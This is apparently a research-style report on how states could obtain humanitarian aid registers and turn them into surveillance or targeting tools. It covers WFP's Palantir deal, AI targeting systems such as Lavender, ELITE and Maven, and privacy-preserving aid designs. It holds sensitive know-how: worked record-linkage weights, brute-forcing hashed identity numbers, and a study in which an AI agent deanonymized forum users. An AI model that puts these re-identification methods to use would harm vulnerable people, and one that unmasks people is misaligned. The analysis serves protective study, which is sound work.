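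The best evidence that DOTS does not hold recipients' names is a complaint by WFP's own auditors that it cannot trace an individual household's missing food. The auditors had no obvious reason to overstate the system's merits. Tech for Bad found that WFP's reporting lists DOTS among the main applications used with SCOPE, for "data reconciliation". The two findings are compatible, because staff could compare the number of rations recorded in SCOPE with the number that left the warehouse without sending any names to DOTS.

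The assurance of "no beneficiary data" is accurate only if it means no records of individuals, because Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* lists data on beneficiaries "in aggregate form" among what the platform handles. Aggregate data can be revealing if the group is small. A local commander could work out almost exactly who they were from a figure showing that 15 households collected food at one village point on Tuesday, and a sudden rise from 15 to 200 shows where a displaced group has gone. Privacy International's *Palantir and the UN's World Food Programme are partnering* warned in 2019 that people could be re-identified or tracked as a group from data without names.

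The objection is more serious because Palantir's other customers include the US military, American intelligence agencies and ICE, and in January 2024 the company agreed a strategic partnership with Israel's Defence Ministry. The open letter argues that information on food routes, obstacles and distribution points could help someone plan to restrict civilians' access to food. Its signatories concede that there is no proof that this has happened, but argue that outsiders could not detect it if it had, because the contract is secret and UN agencies are not subject to freedom of information laws.

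### The leaked audit and the renewal

In August 2026, France 24 and PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, reported on a leaked audit of WFP's partnership with Palantir. The audit, conducted by WFP's inspector general and dated August 2025, rated the failings in privacy and risk management "high priority". As quoted by the Global Digital Justice Forum, the auditors found that privacy concerns about DOTS "have not been adequately addressed" since the partnership began, and that WFP had no clearly defined plan for leaving it. A 2020 legal audit had reportedly flagged contract wording that let Palantir use data for "performance improvement".

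These findings concern how WFP managed the risk and don't show that Palantir misused anything. The 2020 wording might allow the company to train commercial products on WFP's data, or it might only let engineers use error logs to fix faults. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the contract. The audit is not public, so the quotations are those that journalists and campaigners chose.

The lack of an exit plan may matter most. A supplier that can't be replaced can refuse to change its terms, and WFP has less reason to look hard for problems it couldn't act on. In *Undoing Platform Humanitarianism*, Martin and Tsui use the partnership as an example of how heavily aid depends on a few technology companies, and note that years of objections from activists and donors did not end it.

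Critics say WFP renewed the partnership for another five years in the summer of 2026, but they disagree about the month. The open letter, dated September, gives the date as July. Tech for Bad wrote on 11 August that the signing was due that month, and Kimery (2026), in *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks*, wrote that WFP was still preparing to renew as of 10 August. August is therefore more likely, unless the two sides agreed terms in July and signed later. WFP is also due to lead a reform of supply chains across the UN, which could bring other agencies' logistics data onto the platform.

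Global Bar Magazine's *Organisationer uppmanar WFP att bryta med Palantir* (2026) reported in December that more than 130 organisations were still calling on WFP to end its deal with Palantir. Even if every assurance about names is correct, the partnership harms neutrality in a way that better data protection can't fix, because the parties to a war can't see inside DOTS but can find out who built it.

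### Can a supplier's government force it to hand over data?

American law gives the government several ways to demand data from companies. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider of communications or remote computing services must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" even if the server is abroad. Prosecutors generally need a judge's warrant for the content of messages. Intelligence agencies have used Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them direct companies to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without a separate warrant for each person. In 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that Section 702 covers. Orders under either law can come with a ban on telling the customer.

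Whether such an order would produce any data depends on the technical arrangements. If WFP runs the software on servers it controls and holds the only encryption keys, Palantir has little to hand over. If Palantir's engineers can open the database to maintain it, the company arguably controls the data. The contract would probably settle the question, but it is not public. Palantir's general position is that customers own and control their data. *Concerns Regarding Palantir Technologies in NHS Data Systems* (2026), a briefing by the British health charity Medact, cites a Swiss army report that expressed fear that the company would pass data on, but this does not show that it has done so.

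UN immunity should help, because the 1946 convention, which the United States joined in 1970, covers the UN's property and archives even when another body holds them. On a natural reading, this includes WFP's files on a contractor's server, and WFP could ask an American court to cancel an order to hand them over.

To claim immunity, WFP would first have to know about the order. The demand would go to the company, which might be under a gag order or might not realise that the files belonged to the UN. The company could raise the immunity on the UN's behalf, but a firm that depends on defence contracts may not want to fight the government over it. An NGO using the same software has no such protection.

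There is no publicly known case of the United States compelling a supplier to hand over aid recipients' data. But intelligence agencies have targeted aid organisations directly. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 listed UNICEF, the UN Development Programme and the French medical charity Médecins du Monde among the targets of the British agency GCHQ, working with its American counterpart, the NSA. The press reports did not show what GCHQ and the NSA had collected or whether it included data on patients, but they do show that the treaty did not prevent the targeting of UN agencies.

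### Cloud hosts, payment firms and phone companies

Palantir is the most criticised supplier, but aid organisations have many others. WFP's auditors counted more than 163 long-term agreements with technology suppliers in 2024 and found no comprehensive system for managing the risks. Most NGOs rent cloud services for email and files, usually from American companies, and the CLOUD Act still applies to data those companies store in Europe. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

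A software supplier's home government can also disrupt an organisation's access to its own systems. After the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor in 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the Court, which later decided to move to European software. An aid agency in the same position might lose access to its registers just when it needed them. Keeping a copy elsewhere would reduce that risk, but each extra copy could also be stolen.

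Payment companies hold records that are particularly useful to a state. An agency that distributes cash through a bank or mobile money service must supply the company with recipients' names or phone numbers, and the law usually requires the company to check customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. The company then sees when and where each person spends the money. The best-documented case of a state using such records went far beyond aid. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury secretly subpoenaed SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, for data it kept in the United States. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. Transfers between aid organisations also pass through SWIFT, though payments to a family's phone generally don't.

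Careless suppliers can also expose aid data. In 2017 the news agency IRIN, now The New Humanitarian, reported that a competitor of the payment platform RedRose had got into a cloud system that RedRose ran for Catholic Relief Services in West Africa. The competitor could see names, photographs, map coordinates and PIN numbers for more than 8,000 families. It had a commercial motive for publicising the flaw, but an intelligence service could have got in the same way and kept quiet.

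Phone metadata can reveal a beneficiary list even if nobody accesses the agency's database. If an agency texts 10,000 people about a food distribution, the phone company has a log of every number that received the message. In countries where people must show identity papers to buy a SIM card, the company can identify most of the recipients, and it also knows roughly where each phone is. The host authority licenses the phone company and can usually order it to hand over such logs, so the authority could rebuild much of the list without asking the agency. Encrypted apps hide the content of a message but not necessarily who received it. The ICRC and Privacy International warned aid organisations about these traces in a 2018 study, *The Humanitarian Metadata Problem*. An agency can't stop a phone network from recording traffic, so it can only send fewer messages or choose channels more carefully.

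### Staff and commercial chatbots

Employees can also add a new supplier without their employer's knowledge by using commercial AI tools. In a 2025 survey by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space, two organisations that support aid workers, about 70 percent of roughly 2,500 respondents used AI tools at least weekly, mostly commercial ones such as ChatGPT. Only about a fifth said their organisation had a formal AI policy. People interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, so actual use may be lower. In *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis*, Nhando (2026) connects the sector's weak rules on AI with the poor data protection that the Gaza breach exposed.

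The survey doesn't show how many people paste personal data into chatbots, but the temptation is clear. A protection officer with forty interview notes to summarise by the evening can do it in a minute with a chatbot. In the related field of child protection, the privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria found in 2024 that a worker had entered a family's details into ChatGPT while drafting a court report.

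Whether a state can then get the text depends on the kind of account. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order lasted until September and covered consumer accounts, including paid ones, but not the enterprise service. If an aid worker had pasted a refugee's testimony into a personal account that summer and deleted the conversation the same evening, OpenAI would still have kept a copy, which a state could have obtained with a warrant.

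## How can AI turn aid records into tools of surveillance or targeting?

A state that obtains an aid register, whether by agreement, capture or warrant, needs roughly four steps to turn it into a decision about a person. Analysts link the register to files the state already has. They add other sources, such as phone logs and drone footage. Software then scores people by how likely they are to be, for example, fighters or immigrants the government could deport. Finally, someone acts on the score by sending a patrol, refusing a permit or ordering an air strike.

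There is no publicly documented case of an NGO's beneficiary data going through all four steps. But armies and immigration agencies run similar systems on other data, and these give a fair idea of what an aid register would add and how often the results would be wrong.

An aid register would be useful for surveillance or targeting mainly because it is current. Few intelligence services could get such good information from people trying to avoid them. A government's civil registry may list a family at a house that no longer stands, while the family's registration for food links the same names to a working phone number, the other members of the household and where they live now. The family has a strong reason to keep those details up to date, because it could otherwise miss its rations.

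Linking records doesn't require AI, since it relies on statistical methods from the 1960s. Machine learning matters most in the scoring. Language models have also made it practical to use files that nobody previously had time to read. The donor officials Fast describes had PDF and Word reports that no one could combine. A language model can extract names, dates and places from thousands of such documents overnight, so a messy archive no longer protects people very well.

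### Linking a register to another file

Record linkage means deciding which records in separate databases describe the same person. This is easy if both databases contain an identity number, but displaced people have often lost their papers, and clerks spell the same name in different ways. Linkage software therefore compares several fields and adds up the evidence, using a method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969.

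For each field, the method needs the probability m that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person, and the probability u that it agrees when they belong to different people. The value of m is below 1 because people make mistakes and move house. If the field agrees, the pair of records gains log₂(m/u) points, known as the match weight. If it disagrees, the pair gets log₂((1−m)/(1−u)) points, a negative number. Each point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person.

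Suppose a security service is looking for one man in a register of a million people, and he is in it. These values are invented but realistic:

| Field | m | u | Points if it agrees | Points if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family name | 0.9 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| First name | 0.9 | 0.02 | +5.5 | −3.3 |
| Year of birth | 0.8 | 0.02 | +5.3 | −2.3 |
| Father's first name | 0.9 | 0.02 | +5.5 | −3.3 |
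| Home village | 0.8 | 0.005 | +7.3 | −2.3 |
| Phone number | 0.6 | 0.000004 | +17.2 | −1.3 |

For the family name, m/u is 90, so agreement scores log₂(90), or about 6.5 points. Before any comparison, the odds that a particular record is the man's are about one in a million, so it takes 19.9 points to make the odds even. A record that agrees on both of his names and his year of birth scores 17.3 points, which means a 14 percent chance that it is his. About four strangers in the register would match on those three fields by coincidence.

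If his father's first name also matches, the total rises to 22.8 points and the chance to 88 percent. Adding his home village raises the chance to 99.9 percent. A phone number adds almost as many points as the two names and the birth year together, since only the four relatives who share his phone would also match. The phone number and his first name alone give an 87 percent chance.

Leaving out one field can help very little. UNHCR left refugees' areas of origin out of the file it gave Lebanon, but the file did include the father's name, which in the example replaces most of the information lost by omitting the village.

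The calculation assumes that the fields are independent, but in a refugee camp they aren't. Brothers share a family name, a father, a village and often a phone, so the software can give the wrong brother a very high match probability. Neighbours from a village with few family names cause the same problem. Splink, a free program that uses this method, was written by analysts at Britain's Ministry of Justice and can link a million records on a laptop in about a minute. Aid agencies use similar techniques to find families who have registered twice.

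### Searching by fingerprint or iris

Biometric data avoid the spelling problem but are more prone to error when used to identify an unknown person. When a woman collects her food, the scanner compares her fingerprint only with her own record. When a soldier at a checkpoint wants to identify her, the system has to compare her fingerprint with every record in the database, and each comparison is another chance of error.

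If the false match rate is f and the database contains N records, someone who is not in the database has a 1 − (1 − f)^N chance of matching at least one record. At a false match rate of one in a million, that chance is about 1 percent with 10,000 records and 63 percent with a million. A scanner that is nearly perfect at a food distribution point will therefore wrongly identify most of the unregistered people a soldier searches for in a database that size. In a database as large as SCOPE, which has 63.8 million identities, the same scanner would produce an average of about 64 false matches per person.

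The same problem arises when an aid agency looks for duplicate registrations. If such a system already held a million records and 10,000 new arrivals each gave one fingerprint, it would wrongly flag about 6,300 of the arrivals as already registered. Someone would then have to correct the mistakes while the families waited.

Good systems avoid most false matches by combining several measurements. India's identity authority reported in 2012 that it was searching 84 million records using ten fingerprints and both irises, and wrongly matched only 0.057 percent of new applicants. A handheld device that reads one or two fingers can't be nearly as accurate. Operators can also reduce false matches by requiring a closer match, but the system will then miss more people who are in the database, especially manual labourers with worn fingertips, who may be refused food as a result. A missed match may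 also help a fugitive avoid detection.

Face recognition may also make more errors in a camp than in tests on a mixed population. It confuses people of the same sex, age and ethnic origin more often than people who differ, and refugees in one camp tend to have a lot in common and to have relatives there.

### Why scoring a whole population flags mostly the wrong people

Developers usually build a scoring model by training it on data about people the state already regards as fighters. The model picks out patterns in that data, such as whom those people call or how often they move, and then rates everyone else by how closely they resemble them.

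Suppose a model screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 (2 percent) are targets. It flags 90 percent of the targets (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 95 percent of everyone else (its specificity). It finds 18,000 targets and misses 2,000, but it also flags 5 percent of the other 980,000 people, which is 49,000. Of the 67,000 people flagged, about 73 percent are not targets.

The result depends heavily on how rare the targets are and on how often the model wrongly flags other people:

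| Share who are targets | Specificity | People flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 67,000 | 49,000 | 73% |
| 2% | 99.8% | 19,960 | 1,960 | 10% |
| 0.2% | 95% | 51,700 | 49,900 | 97% |
| 0.2% | 99.8% | 3,796 | 1,996 | 53% |

A developer could describe the model in the top row as about 95 percent accurate, because it classifies about that share of the million people correctly. An officer who heard that figure might assume that 95 percent of the people on the list were fighters, when the true share is 27 percent.

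People join an aid register because they are hungry, and very few of them are fighters, so screening the whole register for fighters is close to the worst case for errors. Looking up one named suspect there produces far fewer errors, because other evidence already makes that person more likely to be a fighter. This supports the distinction many charities make between answering a warrant for one person and handing over the whole list.

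Adding aid records to a model that scores people as suspected militants can make its scores more or less accurate. An up-to-date register might clear a grandmother by showing that a suspect's phone now belongs to her. But if the model treats frequent moves or a new SIM card as a sign of militancy, a displaced family's aid file could make the whole family look suspicious.

### Records without names

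Removing the names from a file does not reliably protect the people in it. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed that four places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of people in a phone dataset of 1.5 million users. An anonymous log of food collections also records places and times, though in less detail. Four visits to one site would reveal little because hundreds of neighbours made the same visits, but perhaps only one family collected food at four particular sites on four particular dates.

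Free text used to be safer because someone had to read it. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify people from their writing. They summarised the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers from the summaries. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

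Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on interviews that Anthropic had published with the participants' identities partly redacted. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research and had reason to expect anonymity, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

The Hacker News test was easier than most real cases, as Lermen and colleagues point out, because people who publish a link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. A displaced farmer has also written far less online than a programmer, so the agent would have much less to search. Their second experiment is more relevant to aid because the software matched people across two fixed collections of text without searching the web, and a security service has its own collection of interrogation notes, intercepted messages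 and police files to match against. The software extracted clues from each profile, shortlisted similar ones and used a language model to reason about the best candidates. At a setting where 99 percent of its matches were correct, it linked 45.1 percent of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1 percent for an older method.

Nobody has published such a test on aid records, but an aid worker's case note is full of the same kind of clue. It might mention that a man taught physics, lost a brother at a particular checkpoint and has a daughter with epilepsy. A former neighbour could recognise him from these details even if his name were deleted, and a model could now identify people in the same way across thousands of notes.

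Totals can show where a group has gone and can also make it look hostile. Suppose an agency publishes the number of adults under 50 registered in two valleys. One has 310 women and 290 men, and the other has 340 women and 35 men. An army commander might conclude that the second valley's men have joined the rebels and treat everyone there as hostile, although the men may have left to find work in the city. Donors commonly ask for this breakdown by sex and age.

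Agencies often withhold counts below some minimum, such as ten, so nobody can identify the only disabled widow in a village. That rule protects individuals but would not have hidden either figure for the second valley. To protect the group, the agency would have to publish less detail about the place, delay the figures until people had left, or not publish them at all.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known system for scoring people as potential targets is Israel's Lavender. In April 2024, +972's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, cited six Israeli intelligence officers who said the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. They said the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, along with their homes, for possible air strikes.

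One of the officers reported normally spending only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, just to check that the target was male. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would have taken one analyst about 18 years of full-time work.

According to +972, the army gave this approval after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90 percent were correct. This figure is the share of listed names that were correct, so it already accounts for the base-rate problem. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Some of the reported errors were record linkage errors, involving people who had the same name and nickname as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. Others involved police and civil defence workers whose communication patterns resembled those of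 militants.

A related tool, Where's Daddy?, made the link between a person and a household especially dangerous. According to The Conversation, it alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to their family. Officers preferred to strike at home because the person was easier to find there. An aid register would be valuable to such a tool because it records which people live together and roughly where. It would also show a commander who wanted to spare civilians how many children lived in the building.

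Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared its sources' accounts with The Guardian, which published the army's reply. The army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Even by the army's description, Lavender performs the linking and merging steps. The dispute is over whether it also scores people and how much officers checked the targets.

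Later evidence has strengthened the claim that the army scores people. The Guardian found a recording of a February 2023 lecture in which a data science chief in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, explained how the unit used machine learning to find new militants. Officers started with known members of a group, and software ranked other people by their similarity to them. The speaker said humans still made the decisions. In December 2024 The Washington Post described Lavender as giving people a percentage score. The figure of 37,000 still rests mainly on the officers who spoke to Abraham, and the claim of 20-second reviews rests mainly on one of them. Israel has not published its error rates.

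None of these accounts lists an aid register among Lavender's data sources. The officers described mass surveillance, especially of phones. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian and +972 reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's cloud.

### ELITE and American health records

In the United States, an immigration enforcement tool uses health records. In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described an app that Palantir was building for ICE. The app maps people ICE might deport, brings up a dossier on each one and gives a "confidence score" for their current address. The report drew on internal ICE material and an ICE official's sworn testimony. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* adds that the scores use data from other agencies and the Department of Health and Human Services, which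 runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

The score rates the address rather than the person, which illustrates the value of aid data, because ICE often knows who it is looking for but not where they live. A patient gives an insurer a current address for the same reason a refugee gives one to WFP. If a score of 70 means a 70 percent chance that the address is right, the person won't live at about 30 of every 100 such addresses that officers visit. ICE also uses the map to choose neighbourhoods that may have many possible targets, so a raid can affect people who were never in the data.

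The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had warned that merging government databases would lead to something like ELITE, and called the tool the first evidence that it had been right. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, answered questions about ELITE from Fortune (2026). Palantir also has a $30 million contract, running through 2027, to build ICE a separate platform for tracking immigrants' movements.

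After more than 20 states sued over the sharing of Medicaid data, a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled in December 2025 that ICE could receive some details, such as home addresses and dates of birth, on immigrants in those states who lacked legal status. Health officials then sent ICE far more than the ruling allowed, including a dataset on 7 January 2026 that covered millions of people, some of them immigrants in the country legally. Another dataset, on refugees in Minnesota, included American citizens. Chhabria suspended the sharing in late May.

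Court filings revealed in July that ICE had passed improperly shared Medicaid data to Palantir, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. Palantir replied that its employees use customers' data only to help with integration and analysis, and that it had deleted the dataset on the government's instructions. Nobody has shown that ICE used this dataset to arrest anyone.

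The attempt to delete the file went badly. Health officials accidentally sent it to ICE again that summer. ICE said that it had deleted the second copy and had not used it for law enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen ICE users still had the January version. The ICE official responsible conceded that it was technically difficult to promise that every variation of the file was gone. Aid agencies should not expect much from a deletion clause in a data-sharing agreement, since even a court order did not secure complete deletion here.

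### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, reportedly killing between 150 and 175 people. At least 123 were children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

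In the Iran war, the American military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's Claude model running inside it. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes Maven as a program that merges data, identifies priority targets and helps choose the weapons. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

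The Minab school building was once part of a naval base. According to *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, but a target database still listed it as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database. Officials later reviewed the building several times using satellite images that were seven years old, and did not correct the entry. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials had also bypassed repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence.

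Sources disagree about how much AI was to blame for the school strike in Iran. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting had contributed, along with old intelligence. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people and outdated information. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof takes a similar view in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that the company did not know what part Claude had played, if any, according to The Next Web.

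These accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. A wrong database entry made the school a target, and no AI system created that entry. But a military that picks 1,000 targets in a day has less time to catch a bad entry than one that picks fifty. The Pentagon's findings might settle how the work was divided, but they were still unpublished late in October. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that month that officials planned to withhold them until after the November elections.

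There is no sign that anyone used aid data in the strike on the school at Minab, but the school would probably have been safer if the military had linked its records properly. Aid organisations know where schools and clinics are, often better than an attacking army does, so there is a strong argument for giving armies the locations of buildings. Sharing a location protects a building only if the information reaches the people choosing targets. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked an MSF hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people, days after MSF had sent the military its coordinates. The crew had taken off without the list of protected sites loaded on the aircraft.

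Supporters of Maven hope that it will prevent such mistakes. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that it had done so in its early years. The companion study for Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, found that harm to civilians in Somalia increased after the military introduced Maven there. But strikes and ground fighting also change from year to year, so the finding doesn't show that Maven caused the increase.

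The technology can mislead commanders. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and a commander ordered an attack on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home. The military rejected the claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside.

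### How close aid records have come

The Medicaid case is the nearest documented parallel to an NGO's records feeding such a system. Charities run many American clinics and help patients enrol in Medicaid to cover their treatment. A patient who gave an address to a charity's enrolment worker could therefore end up on an ICE map, even though the charity shared nothing with ICE. This is plausible, but no public account shows it happening to a particular patient.

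In other cases, officials acted on aid records without any scoring. Immigration officers in London did not need AI to detain rough sleepers whose details had come from outreach teams. Myanmar made accusations of terrorism against some of the Rohingya on Bangladesh's lists, without disclosing how it had decided whom to accuse.

The lack of a public case is only moderately reassuring, because armies and enforcement agencies rarely reveal which database supplied an address. But the states with the most advanced systems may have little need for aid records. Israel, for example, would mostly use a list of food aid recipients to update its population registry and phone intelligence. Aid records could be far more useful in a civil war, where a government has lost track of people in rebel areas, or after a mass flight across a border. Governments in those situations used to lack the skilled staff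 to exploit these records, but cheap software is reducing the need for such staff.

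## Can aid be delivered without building a database that a state can use?

Aid organisations handed out food long before they had databases. Most distributions still ran on paper when Wang, Lueks and colleagues worked with the ICRC on a digital replacement, described in *Not Yet Another Digital ID* (2023). In a paper system, a clerk either looks for the recipient's name on a list or accepts a voucher. A list of more than a few hundred people is slow to search, and anyone who takes it learns every name on it. Vouchers avoid the central list, but they are easy to fake and hard for auditors to collect.

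Researchers have since tried to combine the privacy of a voucher with the controls of a database. Any such design has to withstand four threats:

- a lawful demand, when a court or ministry orders the organisation to hand over data;
- a seizure, when soldiers or police take the equipment;
- a hack;
- a curious partner, such as another agency or a supplier that does its job but looks at more than it needs to.

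### Collecting less and deleting early

Data minimisation is the only safeguard that works against all four threats, because nobody can demand, seize or steal a record that doesn't exist. To hand out food, an organisation needs to know how many people are in a household and whether it has already collected this month's ration, but rarely where the family comes from. Vincent Graf Narbel, a technology adviser at the ICRC, says organisations should collect data only at the moment they need it. Once auditors have checked a month's distribution, staff can delete the individual entries and keep the totals. WFP could have cut its SCOPE register by about two-thirds in 2021 by deleting the identities it was no longer actively managing.

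Aid organisations keep data on recipients partly to catch people who register twice. *Data sharing in humanitarian Cash and Voucher Assistance (CVA)* (Tsui, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) reports that one aid organisation's information manager doubted that preventing fraud justified collecting and sharing the data, given what the systems cost. An agency could settle this with its own figures. Suppose it has 10,000 registrations and each ration costs $15 a month. If 15 percent are duplicates, the highest estimate cited in *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026), the agency wastes $22,500 a month. If 1 percent are duplicates, it wastes $1,500, which may not cover the cost of scanners to detect them.

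Deleting records can also hurt the people in them. Many Rohingya refugees had no other proof of where they came from, and they could not have used UNHCR's register to help them return to Myanmar if UNHCR had deleted it. A signed certificate that the family keeps could provide some of the same proof, although people often lose their papers when they flee.

### Why hashing an identity number is weak

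Organisations that can't delete a file often try to hide the identities of the people in it. One common method is to delete the names, but the dates, places and family details that remain can identify people. Another is to replace each identity number with its hash, a string of characters that a standard formula produces from the number. Nobody can run the formula backwards, but the same number always gives the same hash, so two agencies can compare hashes to find people they have both registered, as some aid organisations do.

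The identity numbers can be recovered without running the formula backwards, however. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so a laptop that computes ten million hashes a second can hash them all in 100 seconds and look up every entry in the agency's file. Israeli identity numbers have nine digits, but the last is a check digit calculated from the others, which cuts the time to ten seconds.

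A deliberately slow hashing formula gives less protection against a government that already has a registry of its citizens. If each hash took a tenth of a second, one processor would need more than three years to try a billion numbers, but only a little over two days to try the numbers of two million registered citizens. The same method works on hashed names and birth dates.

Agencies can mix a secret key into every hash so that outsiders can't build a lookup table to reverse them. But all the agencies comparing lists need the same key, so any of them can still build the table, and so can anyone who seizes a laptop with the key on it. Comparing hashes also misses many real duplicates, because different spellings of a name, such as "Fatima" and "Fatema", produce completely different hashes.

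Hashing doesn't work for biometrics. As ICRC (2021) explains, two scans of the same finger are never identical, because of dust, lighting and the angle of the hand. The software has to accept a close match, but similar scans produce unrelated hashes.

### Keeping the biometric on a card

The ICRC adopted a biometrics policy in August 2019. According to an essay from the AI Now Institute (2023), an American research group, the ICRC accepts in the policy that biometrics are useful for aid but rules out creating central biometric databases in the short term. It prefers to store a person's template, the measurements that software extracts from a scan, on a card that the person keeps. When the person collects aid, equipment compares a new scan with the template on the card.

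The ICRC says it is cautious mainly because a stored biometric makes a person identifiable forever, and because protecting such data helps preserve its own neutrality and independence. The rules in ICRC (2019) cover templates as well as raw scans, and restrict transfers to governments, police and courts. Biometric Update reports that an authority can receive biometric data only if five conditions are all met, including the person's permission. People can decline to give biometrics.

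If the ICRC stores people's data only on cards they carry, there is no central file for a court to demand or a hacker to copy, and an army would have to collect the cards one at a time. But a soldier who finds a card in someone's pocket can see immediately that the person has had help from the ICRC, which would not be obvious if their fingerprint were held only in a distant database.

The policy also makes it harder to stop people registering twice, because someone who wants a second ration can leave the first card at home. The ICRC therefore needed one way to stop people collecting twice with their existing cards and another to stop them getting a second set.

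### A card that proves a right to food

Wang and colleagues, from the Swiss institute EPFL, the German research centre CISPA and the ICRC, designed a system for collecting aid. It works like this when the recipient uses a smart card:

1. Staff at a registration station check with community elders, for example, that a household qualifies. They load its ration, say five bags of rice a month, onto a card with a random cancellation number. The card generates a secret household key, which the station never sees.
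2. At the distribution station, a reader sends the card the current month and a blocklist of cancelled cards. The card stops if it is on the blocklist or has already answered for that month.
3. The card combines the household key with the month to produce a tag. All the family's cards have the same key, so they produce the same tag in May. June's tag looks unrelated to anyone who doesn't have the key.
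4. The card sends the tag, the size of the ration and a digital signature that proves the card is genuine. If the station has not seen the tag before, staff hand over the rice.

Auditors then have to check the total without seeing who received what. The card therefore records each ration as a commitment, C = gᵐ × hʳ, where m is the number of bags, r is a random number that hides m, and g and h are fixed public values. Multiplying commitments produces a commitment to the sum of their amounts. If three households received 3, 5 and 2 bags, the product is a commitment to 10, and the station can prove that total without revealing the separate amounts. If 14 bags have left the warehouse, the auditor knows that four are unaccounted for.

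| Party | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Registration station | Who is in the household and what it should receive, but not when or where it collects |
| Distribution station | The size of the ration and a tag that changes every month |
| Auditor | The number of collections, the total handed out and the blocklist |

Wang and colleagues proved that a distribution station can't tell two households apart as long as their rations are the same size. If only one family in the camp receives eleven bags, the station can follow it from month to month. The proof also doesn't cover an attack that would need both stations to cooperate, in which someone who knew a household's cancellation number could add it to the blocklist and watch whose card stopped working.

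The design still requires a register, because staff must be able to cancel lost cards. The registration station keeps a list that links each household to its cancellation number. A state that seized this list would learn who had registered, but not who had collected food or when. The ICRC could keep the list in Geneva, but field staff would then need a connection to replace a card.

On a real smart card, the exchange took less than five seconds with 512 cancelled cards on the blocklist. Checking the blocklist took 3.3 seconds of that, and the time grows in proportion to the list's length, so with 5,000 lost cards the check would take about half a minute per person. The card works offline, but if there are several distribution sites, they must exchange their lists of used tags, by USB stick if necessary, or a family could collect aid at each one.

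All the cards share one signing key. Someone who extracted it could invent households and claim food for them, but could not trace other families, since each has its own household key. A smartphone version avoids the shared key by giving each phone its own credential, and it also finished within seconds in tests with about a thousand blocked households. But if the phone used the mobile network, the operator could tell who was collecting aid. Using QR codes instead is more private but slower.

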